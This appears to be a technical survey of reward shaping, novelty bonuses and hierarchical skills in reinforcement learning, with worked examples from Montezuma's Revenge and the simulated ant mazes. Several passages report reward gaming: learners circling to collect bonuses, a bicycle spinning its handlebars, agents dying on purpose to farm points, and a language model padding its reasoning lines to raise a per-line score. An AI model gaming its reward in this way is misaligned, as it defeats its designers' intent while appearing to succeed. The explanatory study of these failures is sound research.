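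| | Original reward | With naive bonus | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| C to the goal | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Total for going straight to the goal | 8.1 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Total for circling for ever | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |

With the naive bonus, the learner earns more by circling forever than by reaching the goal. The potential-based bonus leaves the totals the same as in the original task because the starting potential is 0. The step into the goal now earns only 4, but turning back loses 6, so the difference between them is still 10.

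The formula needs the discount factor. If the designer rewarded the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), each lap would give the learner a net gain of 0.84, because the gains come before the losses and are discounted less. With this reward and potentials about four times as large, circling would again earn more than going to the goal. The condition on the final state is also necessary. If a time limit ends an attempt in a state with a high potential and the designer does not reset that potential to 0, the learner gains reward just for being there when time runs out.

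Ng and colleagues also showed that only potential-based bonuses keep this guarantee in every environment. Any other kind of bonus will change the best policy in some task. A designer who knows the task may still find a different bonus that is harmless there, but will have to check.

### How much help the bonus gives

The ideal potential is the true value of each state, the reward the learner could expect from there if it acted as well as possible. Any mistake would then immediately produce a loss. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the delay before a learner can judge an action accurately the "reward horizon", and shows that a bonus based on this potential reduces it to a single step. But finding the true value of every state amounts to solving the task.

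Rough estimates of progress can be enough to speed up learning. Ng and colleagues used a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the rough number of steps remaining, calculated by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. In a harder version, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. Laud notes that learning was faster in these experiments, but that Ng and colleagues' paper had no theory of which potentials would speed learning up and which would slow it down.

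*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) provided part of the answer. The proof concerns learners that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward for taking each action in each state. One learner receives the potential-based bonus. The other instead has Φ(s) added to all its starting estimates for state s. After a step from s to s′, each learner corrects its estimate according to the difference between what it predicted and what happened. The quantity γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters this difference for both learners, through the bonus for the first and through the starting estimates for the second. If the two have the same experiences, they therefore make the same corrections throughout.

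They also act in the same way, because Φ(s) raises the estimates for all the actions in a state equally, and most methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between estimates. So a potential-based bonus helps such a learner no more than good initial guesses would. When the learner first reaches a state, the bonus gives it no preference among the actions there. The bonus helps only after the learner has tried an action and seen where it leads.

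The learner still has to find the goal at least once. Wiewiora, citing Koenig and Simmons, notes that starting values that are too low can make this search exponentially long. A badly chosen potential can therefore make exploration worse, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

A potential-based bonus may make no difference to GRPO, the algorithm that compares whole attempts at the same question. In the ten-step arithmetic problem, if the potential is the number of correct lines so far, γ is 1 and the final potential is 0, the bonuses for each attempt add up to −Φ(s₀). This sum is the same for all eight attempts in a group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Eight failures still produce no update, even if one of them had nine correct lines. The bonus can help only algorithms that judge individual steps using estimates of what will follow.

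To reward the attempt with nine correct lines, a designer has to let it keep the credit for those lines even though the final answer is wrong. This gives up the general guarantee. Some designers accept that risk, for example when they reward an agent in the game Minecraft for each milestone on the way to a diamond. Rewarding each milestone only once at least prevents the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

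### When the measure of progress is wrong

Even a bonus free of loops can encourage the wrong behaviour. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) describes a controller that could look ahead in the simulator. At each moment it tried pushing the handlebars left, pushing them right and leaving them alone, and followed each choice until the bicycle crashed. It then picked the choice that scored best.

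When Cook rewarded time spent upright, the bicycle slowed almost to a halt and balanced by spinning its handlebars in circles. Cook then rewarded speed, and the bicycle swooped from side to side because each swoop briefly made it faster. When Cook rewarded a straight path, the bicycle rode very straight but fell at once, because staying up requires some steering. Each score measured only one part of good cycling. Cook considered combining them, but suspected that the problem would then become how long it took people to learn to program the reward.

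Cook found a solution by having people control the virtual bicycle from a keyboard. They reported that the important thing was to manage its lean, so he built a controller with two artificial neurons on that principle. One neuron calculated how far the bicycle should lean to turn towards its target, and the other pushed the handlebars to produce that lean. Without any reward training, the controller worked almost immediately and steered better than the people had.

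Laud tested a simulated two-legged walker with and without shaping. In a simple version of the task, Laud rewarded the walker according to fixed assumptions about the best step size. When the rewards favoured large steps, which were the fastest, the walker learned quickly and walked far. When they favoured small or medium steps, the mistaken assumption limited what the walker learned, and it never did well.

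Laud then let the learner adjust the shaping rewards from its own experience. The walker now covered more than 11 metres whichever step size it started with, and got there sooner than a walker without shaping. In a more detailed simulation with random effects, the adjustable version averaged more than 10 metres after 10,000 episodes, compared with less than 8 without shaping. It had already passed the best result without shaping after 2,000 episodes. Laud had to divide the bonus by four because the full bonus reacted too strongly to bad luck. The walker without shaping also improved steadily, so shaping saved time on a task that the walker could also learn without it.

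The guarantee for potential-based bonuses does not cover problems of this kind, because it concerns which policy is best, and a training run may still settle on another. In one experiment in *RECREG* (2026), which deals with learning under safety rules, automatically generated potentials made training slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy. A different shaping method on the same task improved stability and reached the optimum. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues say that designing and tuning the reward is often the main difficulty in getting reinforcement learning to work, and warn that naive rewards can conflict with the intended behaviour.

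In its account of the racing game, OpenAI suggested that an agent might learn a "common sense" reward from many similar games, in which finishing the race would normally matter, but added that this reward could also be wrong. Language models offer another source of common sense. Eureka, a system introduced in 2023, gives a language model the code for a simulated robot's environment and asks it to write several reward functions. The system trains a policy with each one, measures the results with a separate score for the task itself, and returns them to the model so that it can write better versions. On most of the test tasks, these rewards worked better than ones written by human experts. The knowledge of which steps lead to the goal comes largely from the model's training text, and the method needs many extra training runs. The separate score is essential, because a reward function that favours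 circling would look excellent if the system judged it by the total reward it gave.

A language model can also judge the progress of another model's reasoning, line by line. If every correct line earns a point, the model being trained can raise its score by splitting one step into three or repeating what it has already shown, much as the bicycle gained by circling. A designer could instead score each line by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. This scoring has the potential-based form, and padding would earn nothing. But the designer needs an estimate of that chance, and one based on the model's own attempts to finish the solution is easy to get near the end and hard to get at the beginning. In the ten-step problem, the model succeeds half the time after nine correct lines, but only once in 512 attempts after one.

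## Montezuma's Revenge: rewarding novelty

To shape behaviour, somebody has to know, or guess well, which steps lead towards the goal. A novelty bonus requires less knowledge. The learner earns extra reward for reaching a situation it has rarely or never met, whether or not that situation is relevant to the task. Researchers have often tested this idea on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game for the Atari 2600 console in which the player explores an underground maze of rooms full of traps.

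### The first room

The player starts near the top of the first room and has to fetch a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, and climb one more ladder to the key. The player earns no points until reaching the key, which is worth 100. Opening a door with it earns another 300. The player loses a life after a bad fall or contact with the enemy.

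DeepMind's DQN of 2015 scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames of training, or about 39 days of continuous play. It explored using a rule called ε-greedy, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated future reward. Until the agent reaches the key, it receives no reward, so its estimates don't help it choose which way to go. It can reach the key only if random actions happen to produce the whole chain of jumps.

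Much longer training did not solve the problem. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) note in *Go-Explore* that standard algorithms without a novelty bonus had trained on up to 22 billion frames, more than eleven years of play. They still scored 2,500 points or less and never finished the 24-room first level.

### Estimating visits from the screen

The simplest novelty bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to the same state, but exact visit counts are of little use when the same screen rarely recurs. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the count with an estimate called a pseudo-count.

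They used a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of the screens it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives a screen before learning from it, and ρ′ the probability it would give the same screen immediately afterwards. If the model were simply counting, and had seen this screen N times in n frames, then ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives

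N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ is 0.02 and ρ′ is 0.0297, the pseudo-count is about 2. With the same ρ and a ρ′ of 0.0201, one more sighting has hardly changed the model, and the pseudo-count is about 196. The model also generalises, so a screen the agent has never seen can have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

The agent then receives a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01). This is 0.5 for a new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty of a statistical estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus shrinking as 1/N fades too fast to guarantee nearly optimal behaviour.

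They checked the estimate on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their test agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, rose during the walking periods, and always stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but they were in the right order, which matters more for a bonus than their exact size.

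The agent still has to reach each new place for the first time through random actions. The bonus helps by training it to return to the edge of what it has explored, where the next new place may be only a few lucky moves away.

Within 50 million frames, a version of DQN with the bonus learned to pass consistently through 15 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues had also changed how the agent calculated its future reward, which improved results with and without the bonus. They then added the bonus to another algorithm, A3C, and tested it on 60 Atari games. The number of games on which A3C did little better than random play fell from 15 to 10.

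### Rewarding errors of prediction

Another way to detect novelty is to have the agent predict something and reward it for being wrong. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) point out that an ordinary reward is a fixed function of the environment, whereas this kind depends on what the agent has already experienced. The agent can therefore get a large reward for entering a room at first and none for entering the same room later.

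The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a network called a forward model to predict the next situation from the current one and the agent's action. The bonus is the squared error of this prediction. Predicting every pixel would reward the agent for irrelevant details, so ICM first turns each screen into a short list of features. It learns these features by training another network to work out which action the agent took between two successive screens. Details that the agent cannot influence do not help with that task, so the features tend to leave them out.

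*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that agents trained only on curiosity, with no reward from the game, learned to play many Atari games. The method did less well on Montezuma's Revenge, averaging 2,796 points in a comparison by Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021).

Random network distillation, or RND, changes what the agent has to predict. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) give a "target" network random weights that never change. This network turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent visits. Its error is small on screens like those it has trained on and larger on unfamiliar ones, so the squared error can serve as the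 bonus.

Burda and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit and varied the proportions. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit.

Burda and colleagues also changed how reward is counted when the player runs out of lives. Normally an agent counts no reward beyond the end of an episode, which strongly discourages risky jumps towards unknown rooms. They let the novelty bonuses continue to count across a "game over", because the agent can always start again and explore further. They did not do this for the game's own points, because the agent could then have collected an early reward, died on purpose and repeated the cycle, much as the simulated bicycle rode in circles. The agent therefore kept two estimates, one of future points and one of future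 novelty.

Even when it received none of the game's points, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. Novelty and progress partly coincide in this game because the player needs keys to open the doors to new rooms. With the points added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. The method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Most of these experiments used 1.97 billion frames each, which is about a year of continuous play and roughly twenty times as many frames as the pseudo-count agent needed to reach 6,600 points.

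### The noisy television

Suppose a maze contains a television that shows random static. A forward model can never learn to predict the next picture, so an agent rewarded for the model's prediction errors may earn more by watching television than by exploring. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) calls this the "couch-potato" issue. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested it by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

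Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can fail, and only the first is a sign of novelty: the predictor has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the predictor lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training has not found a good solution.

Visit counts work well if the television has a limited number of pictures, because the agent eventually uses up the bonus for each. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that counting reliably avoided the trap in small grid worlds but is not feasible in environments with very many states. If the static never repeats, an exact count treats every picture as new, and a pseudo-count protects the agent only if its density model treats all static as nearly the same.

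ICM's features leave out static that the agent cannot affect. But if the agent has a remote control, its actions affect the picture, and ICM becomes vulnerable to the static.

RND removes the error that comes from being unable to predict which picture comes next, because its target network always gives the same output for the same picture. But each picture of static is new to the predictor, so its error stays high unless it generalises well. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent searching a three-dimensional maze for a red box carried a television that it could watch at any time, with an unlimited supply of random pictures. RND gave its largest bonuses for watching the television. Adding a memory that detected familiar kinds of surprise made the agent watch less but did not remove the attraction.

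*Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* trains the agent's internal codes for successive screens to be as similar as possible. The codes for random pictures then all move towards the same average, which is easy to predict.

### Do the bonuses help on other games?

The published scores for these methods came from different learning algorithms, amounts of training and game settings. Ali Taïga and colleagues compared the bonuses under the same conditions. They added each one to Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, trained each agent for 200 million frames and averaged the results over five runs. The previous action was repeated a quarter of the time to prevent agents from memorising a fixed sequence. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was standard practice, and then tested them on 60 games.

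Bellemare and colleagues had identified seven of these games as especially hard to explore because rewards are sparse. The average scores on them were:

| Game | ε-greedy, no bonus | Pseudo-counts | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −35.9 | −1.8 |
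| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts and RND both raised the score more than sixfold, and RND was hardly better than pseudo-counts, the older method. On the other six games, no bonus clearly beat occasional random actions, and on Gravitar every bonus did substantially worse.

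The bonuses could also lower scores on games that are easy to explore. RND scored 2,675 on Chopper Command, compared with 12,578 for ε-greedy, and ICM scored 32 on the racing game Enduro, compared with 2,153 for ε-greedy. Other scores improved. Pseudo-counts, for example, raised the score on Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028. Over the whole set, the gains and losses roughly balanced, and the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on the other games.

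Ali Taïga and colleagues tried two ways to get better results from the bonuses. They retuned pseudo-counts and RND on five other games, which improved results on those games but not on easy games outside that set. They also extended training to a billion frames, but this generally did not help on the hard games, and on Montezuma's Revenge only RND improved.

They suggest that better learning algorithms had made the bonuses partly redundant. The seven games became known as hard when DQN failed on them. Rainbow replays the most informative parts of its past experience more often, so it can learn a lot from a rare success without a bonus to make it repeat that success.

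The comparison was not entirely fair to RND. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, an earlier version of the study, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used only RND's bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to its original score. They add that those techniques might also have helped the other bonuses. The study is therefore good evidence that the bonus alone does not explain the published progress, but weaker evidence about what a complete system can do.

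In 2020 Badia and colleagues at DeepMind presented such a system, Agent57. It combines two measures of novelty, one that compares the current situation with others in the same episode and one that uses RND to track novelty over all of training. The agent learns a family of policies that give novelty different weights, down to zero, and a separate controller learns which work best in each game. The novelty bonus can therefore help in Montezuma's Revenge without hurting performance in a game like Chopper Command.

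Agent57 was the first system to beat the average human score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, and it scored about 9,350 on Montezuma's Revenge. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the human score on every game, equal to about 42 years of play. That is some 400 times as many frames as each agent used in the Ali Taïga comparison. In 2022 a successor, MEME, did the same with about 390 million frames. Novelty bonuses can therefore be part of an agent that plays well across the whole set, but these results do not refute the findings of Ali Taïga and colleagues, because both systems also changed much else about how the agent learned.

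### Go-Explore: returning before exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failures of bonus-driven agents largely to two faults, which they call detachment and derailment.

Detachment occurs when an agent fails to return to a promising area that it has only partly explored. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, then wanders into the eastern one and explores all of it. The agent would still earn a large bonus in the unexplored half of the western maze, but it has already used up the bonus along the way there, so no reward leads it back. Its network may also have forgotten the route.

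Derailment happens when an agent is trying to return to a place it has visited, and the random actions that the learning algorithm adds for exploration throw it off a difficult route. If the route takes 300 exact actions and each has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random one, the agent gets through with no replacements only about 5% of the time.

Go-Explore deals with both faults by keeping a list of places and returning to them before it explores. To decide what counts as a place, it shrinks the screen to a greyscale picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Screens that look the same at this resolution belong to the same "cell". The first phase of the algorithm starts with an archive containing only the opening cell and repeats these steps:

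1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones, such as those that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new cells. Every cell keeps some chance of selection.
2. Return to that cell without any random exploration. The simplest way is to restore a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, with the route to each. If the agent has found a better route to an old cell, replace the previous one.

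The archive prevents detachment because the agent can always go back to a place it has left. Restoring the game prevents derailment and also saves time. On the 20-position combination lock, a learner that can restore its last correct position needs at most 40 actions, two for each position, instead of 230.

The first phase produces recordings of successful play, not a policy. A single delayed jump can ruin the rest of a recording. In the second phase, Go-Explore trains a neural network to achieve similar scores when the game includes random disturbances. It starts the network near the end of a recording, lets it practise until it does at least as well as the recording, and then moves the starting point further back. Each stage begins close to a reward that the network can already reach. Methods of this kind normally start from human play, but Go-Explore uses the recordings from its first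 phase.

Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier methods with novelty bonuses. Ecoffet and colleagues then redefined the first phase's cells using the character's position, room, level and keys. They wrote simple programs to extract most of this from the screen and used what they knew about the game's map. The average rose to 666,474, and the best run scored over 18 million and completed 1,441 levels, well beyond the human world record. On Pitfall, the version with game knowledge averaged 59,494. No earlier algorithm had averaged more than 0 on that game without using human demonstrations or being tested in a fully predictable version of it. In both games, the final network received only the pixels as input.

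Critics objected that an ordinary player cannot restore a saved game at will, and a robot cannot return the physical world to an earlier state. The competing methods had trained without this help, and resetting removes much of the difficulty from a game that a designer has made unpredictable. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that their records depend on allowing training in a predictable game, as long as the final test includes randomness. That condition is reasonable for a task with a good simulator, but it means the scores are not a fair comparison of exploration methods.

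Restoring states was not enough by itself, however. Ecoffet and colleagues note that a standard planning algorithm, which could also search inside the game emulator, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2021 the same group published a version that trained a policy to return to its chosen cells. It averaged nearly 98,000 points on the game without restoring any states, though it used game knowledge to define the cells. Returning before exploring therefore works without saved states, but the need for a good definition of a cell is harder to remove. The fifteenfold difference between the two 2019 versions shows how much that definition matters.

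### A porpoise that had to do something new

Animal trainers had tried rewarding novelty long before these experiments. In *The Creative Porpoise* (1969), Karen Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly describe work with two rough-toothed porpoises at Sea Life Park in Hawaii. The trainers gave fish only for movements they had not rewarded in earlier sessions. A movement that earned fish one day would earn nothing the next, whereas a count-based bonus falls gradually.

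Over several days, the first porpoise began to produce a range of behaviour the trainers had never seen from it. It flipped in the air, glided with its tail out of the water and skidded along the floor of the tank. Some of these movements were as complex as those trainers usually have to shape step by step. The second porpoise, trained the same way, also began to produce new movements.

The trainers did not need to think of any of these movements beforehand, but they had to judge whether each one was new. People can easily see that a backward flip differs from a leap and that two slightly different leaps are much the same. A computer needs some way to make the same judgement, such as a density model, a set of learned features or Go-Explore's tiny pictures.

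### Novelty search in robot swarms

In evolutionary robotics, novelty search replaces the usual measure of fitness altogether. Each candidate controller receives a score for how differently it behaves from those already tested. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, give the standard formula:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

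Here the experimenter describes each controller's behaviour as a list of numbers. The behaviours μ₁ to μ_k are the k most similar to the one being scored, taken from the current population and an archive of past behaviours. A controller that behaves unlike any of them scores highly and is more likely to have offspring, even if it is useless at the task.

Gomes and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots that had to share one charging station. A full battery lasted 100 to 200 seconds, depending on the robot's speed, and each trial lasted 250 seconds. To survive, a robot had to find the station, charge, then leave room for the others. Only about 1% of randomly generated controllers kept even one robot alive to the end.

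The fitness measure gave 90% of its weight to the share of robots that survived and 10% to their average energy. Gomes and colleagues added the energy term, a form of shaping, because survival alone would usually have given the first generation identical scores. But the term also gave slightly higher scores to robots that barely moved, which saved energy but made them less likely to find the station. In other runs, a single robot found the station and stayed there while the rest ran out of power. Evolution by fitness came close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs, and in another 10 it never found a controller that let even one robot survive consistently.

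Novelty search consistently reached high scores, with four or five robots surviving in the best solutions. It described behaviour with only two measures, the number of survivors and the average energy of the living robots. When Gomes and colleagues added the robots' speed and their distance from the station, the results were significantly worse. There were now many easy ways to behave differently without keeping any robots alive, and the search mostly explored those.

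Novelty search therefore still relied on information about the task. The two numbers that worked best were almost the same as those in the fitness measure, but evolution no longer had to improve them at every step, so it could leave the dead end of standing still. In a simpler task, where seven robots had to gather in one place, fitness-based search and novelty search reached similar scores. But only novelty search commonly found solutions in which the robots first spread out along the walls, because the fitness measure penalised spreading out.

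Gomes and Christensen (2013), in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, reduced the need to design a description of behaviour for each task. They compared swarms by the robots' sensor readings and motor commands, and found solutions as good as those from custom descriptions. However, they combined the novelty score with fitness in these experiments, so the goal still guided the search.

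Selecting for novelty can also change how readily a population produces new behaviour. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) ran evolution for 1,000 generations on a toy problem, a simulated maze and a robot arm that pushes a ball. They measured this ability by generating thousands of mutated offspring and recording how much of the space of possible outcomes the offspring covered. Coverage rose under novelty search and stayed high, even after the population had reached the limits of what was possible. They explain that a behaviour loses its novelty as similar ones become common, so the individuals that keep succeeding are those whose offspring behave differently. The porpoises may have learned something similar within a lifetime, since varying their behaviour was the only habit that kept earning them fish.

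### Exploration in 2025 and 2026

Agents beat average human scores on Montezuma's Revenge long ago, but researchers are still working on the weaknesses of novelty bonuses. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) returned to the noisy television in a small maze, comparing RND with SGCRL, which gives the agent a goal to reach and no novelty bonus. The television reduced the success rate by about 11% for RND and 8% for SGCRL, a small difference. But the RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television, even after it had found the goal. It visited 91% of the states, including the many meaningless ones that the television created, while the SGCRL agent visited 36%. An agent can therefore appear to explore more thoroughly while learning little that helps with its task.

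Sotirchos and colleagues also argued, in February 2026, that novelty bonuses are a form of shaping and can lead the agent to settle on a worse policy. The bonuses described here lack the potential-based form that would rule this out. Sotirchos and colleagues objected too that Go-Explore depends on hand-designed rules for choosing places.

Their own agent also returns to the edge of known territory before going further, and it judges a place by how familiar the whole route to it is. A state visited N times has a familiarity of N/(N + 1), and a route's familiarity is the product of these values along it. If a route passes through ten states visited nine times each, its familiarity is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. After 99 visits to each state, it is about 0.90. Once a route's familiarity passes a threshold, the agent stops practising it and chooses goals further out. A longer route needs more practice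 to reach the same threshold, which makes sense because there are more places to go wrong.

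## Simulated ants in mazes: building on learned skills

An agent with a novelty bonus still has to reach each new place one small action at a time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives it larger actions to choose from. Similarly, a person crossing a building can think about doors and corridors instead of individual muscles because they already know how to walk. Researchers often test this idea on a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant", which has to learn to walk and to find its way through a maze at the same time.

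### The ant's tasks

The ant has two motors in each leg, so every action consists of eight numbers, one for the force at each joint. Three standard tasks are:

- Ant Maze: the ant has to walk through a U-shaped corridor to a target at the far end.
- Ant Push: a movable block stands in the way. An ant that heads straight for the target pushes the block further into the passage and shuts itself out. It has to go round to the left and push the block aside.
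- Ant Fall: the ant has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. If it misplaces the block, it cannot recover.

*S3* (2026), a paper on choosing subgoals, still used all three in July 2026.

The reward differs between versions of the maze task. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) introduced the task and rewarded the robot only when it reached the goal. *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that algorithms with naive exploration could not solve that version. Many later experiments reward the ant at every step for being close to the target. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) includes a maze with each kind of reward.

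A distance reward gives the ant something to learn from immediately, but it can also steer the ant the wrong way. In one common layout, the ant starts 16 units from the target with a wall in between. The corridor first leads to a corner about 22.6 units from the target, so the ant's reward has to fall before it can rise.

### What a skill saves

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, defined skills formally under the name "options". An option has three parts:

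1. a set of states in which the agent may start it;
2. a policy that chooses actions while it runs;
3. a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state.

An option for leaving a room might start anywhere in the room, steer the agent towards the door and end on the other side. The agent chooses it as it would choose a single action.

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain that researchers first introduced hierarchies to help with delayed rewards, because credit for a success then has to travel back through fewer decisions. Skills can also make the first success far more likely. If a task takes 20 moves, with four possible actions at each, there are 4^20 sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. An agent with four skills of five moves each chooses only four times, which gives 4^4 = 256 sequences.

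This works only if the right skills are in the set. There are 1,024 possible sequences of five moves. If the solution consists of four different sequences, a random set of four skills has about a 1 in 45 billion chance of containing them all, so most of the search now goes into finding the skills instead of solving the task.

The bootstrapping problem also applies to learning each skill. But short skills are much easier to find if each has its own reward. Random search would then need about 1,024 attempts for each of the four skills and another 256 to combine them, or 4,352 in total. Finding a source for these separate rewards is difficult.

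### Subgoals from a higher-level policy

HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, uses one policy to set goals for another. Every ten steps, a higher-level policy chooses a desired change in the position of the ant's body and limbs. A lower-level policy controls the joints and receives the reward

r = −‖s_t + g_t − s_(t+1)‖

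Here s_t is the ant's position before the step, g_t is the requested change in position, and s_(t+1) is the position afterwards. The double bars stand for distance, so the reward rises towards zero as the ant approaches the requested position. After each step, HIRO subtracts the ant's movement from the requested change, which keeps the target in the same place.

Even an ant that cannot walk will be closer to the goal after some steps than after others, so the lower-level policy can start learning before the higher-level policy has learned anything about the maze. The higher-level policy learns from the task's own reward, added up over ten steps, and makes only 50 decisions in a 500-step attempt.

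Training both policies together makes old experience misleading. Suppose the higher-level policy once set the goal of stepping forward and the ant, which could not yet walk, fell to the left. A better-trained ant given the same goal would step forward. HIRO therefore replaces the recorded goal with one that would make the current lower-level policy likely to repeat the recorded actions. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the movement that happened, and eight random variations on that movement.

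Within ten million steps, about 12 days of simulated time, HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99% of attempts at Ant Maze, 92% at Ant Push and 66% at Ant Fall. A learner without a hierarchy made almost no progress. SNN4HRL, the method from the 2017 paper, learns skills in advance and then keeps them fixed. Its success rates on the same three tasks were 0%, 2% and 0%, even with 40 million steps.

In these experiments, the ant received a distance reward at every step, and in Ant Maze the target moved to a random place for each training attempt, so some targets were easy to reach. The results therefore do not show that a hierarchical agent can find a reward that comes only at the goal. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) gives stronger evidence. Its hierarchical agent, Director, received images from a first-person camera and a reward only inside the goal zone. It learned to reach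 the goal reliably in all four mazes, though the larger ones took longer.

### Small tasks with their own rewards

A designer can also define several small tasks and train a separate policy for each. Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) did this with a robot arm in *Learning by Playing*, using a method called Scheduled Auxiliary Control. The main task was to stack two blocks, and the arm earned a reward only when the top block rested on the other and touched neither the arm nor the ground. The auxiliary tasks had equally simple rewards, such as those for touching something, moving a block, or bringing two blocks close together in the camera's view.

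Each simulated attempt lasted 360 steps, and a scheduler chose which policy controlled the arm in each half. Every policy learned from all the recorded experience, so the stacking policy could learn from a success achieved by another policy. Learning one small task also made others easier to learn. For example, a policy that has learned to move a block leaves the arm close to it, which makes an accidental lift more likely.

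For this reason, even choosing tasks at random was enough for the agent to learn stacking. This took about 5,000 attempts on each of 36 simulated arms, or 180,000 altogether. Learning was faster with a second scheduler, which favoured the choices that had led to the most main-task reward in the last 50 attempts. A standard algorithm without auxiliary tasks never learned to stack. When the agent learned the auxiliary tasks but let only the main policy control the arm, it learned to stack later and less reliably, so much of the benefit came from letting the auxiliary policies control the arm too.

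In a harder test, the arm had to put two blocks into a box with a lid, and only the learned scheduler succeeded. On a real arm with simplified controls, the method learned to lift a block in about ten hours and then succeeded in all of roughly 50 trials.

This method resembles shaping because people choose the intermediate steps, but the rewards for those steps train separate policies. The main policy therefore gets no reward for touching a block over and over, as the simulated bicycle did for riding in circles. The designers still have to guess which small tasks will help. Riedmiller and colleagues could reuse their set of tasks when they replaced one block with a banana-shaped object, but for the task with the box they added rewards for holding each object above the box.

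### Skills without a task

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, removed the task reward altogether. Their method, DIAYN, trains skills to be distinguishable:

1. Choose one of N numbered skills at random and let it control the agent for a whole episode.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to identify the skill from the states the agent visits.
3. In each state s, give the agent the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z). Here q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill z, and p(z) is 1/N, the probability of guessing it by chance.
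4. Add a reward for acting randomly, which pushes the skills apart because they must remain recognisable despite the randomness.

With eight skills, the reward in step 3 is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance and about 2.08 when it identifies the skill with certainty. Small accidental differences between skills are enough to start the process. If one skill leans left slightly more often than the others, it receives slightly more reward, and training increases the difference.

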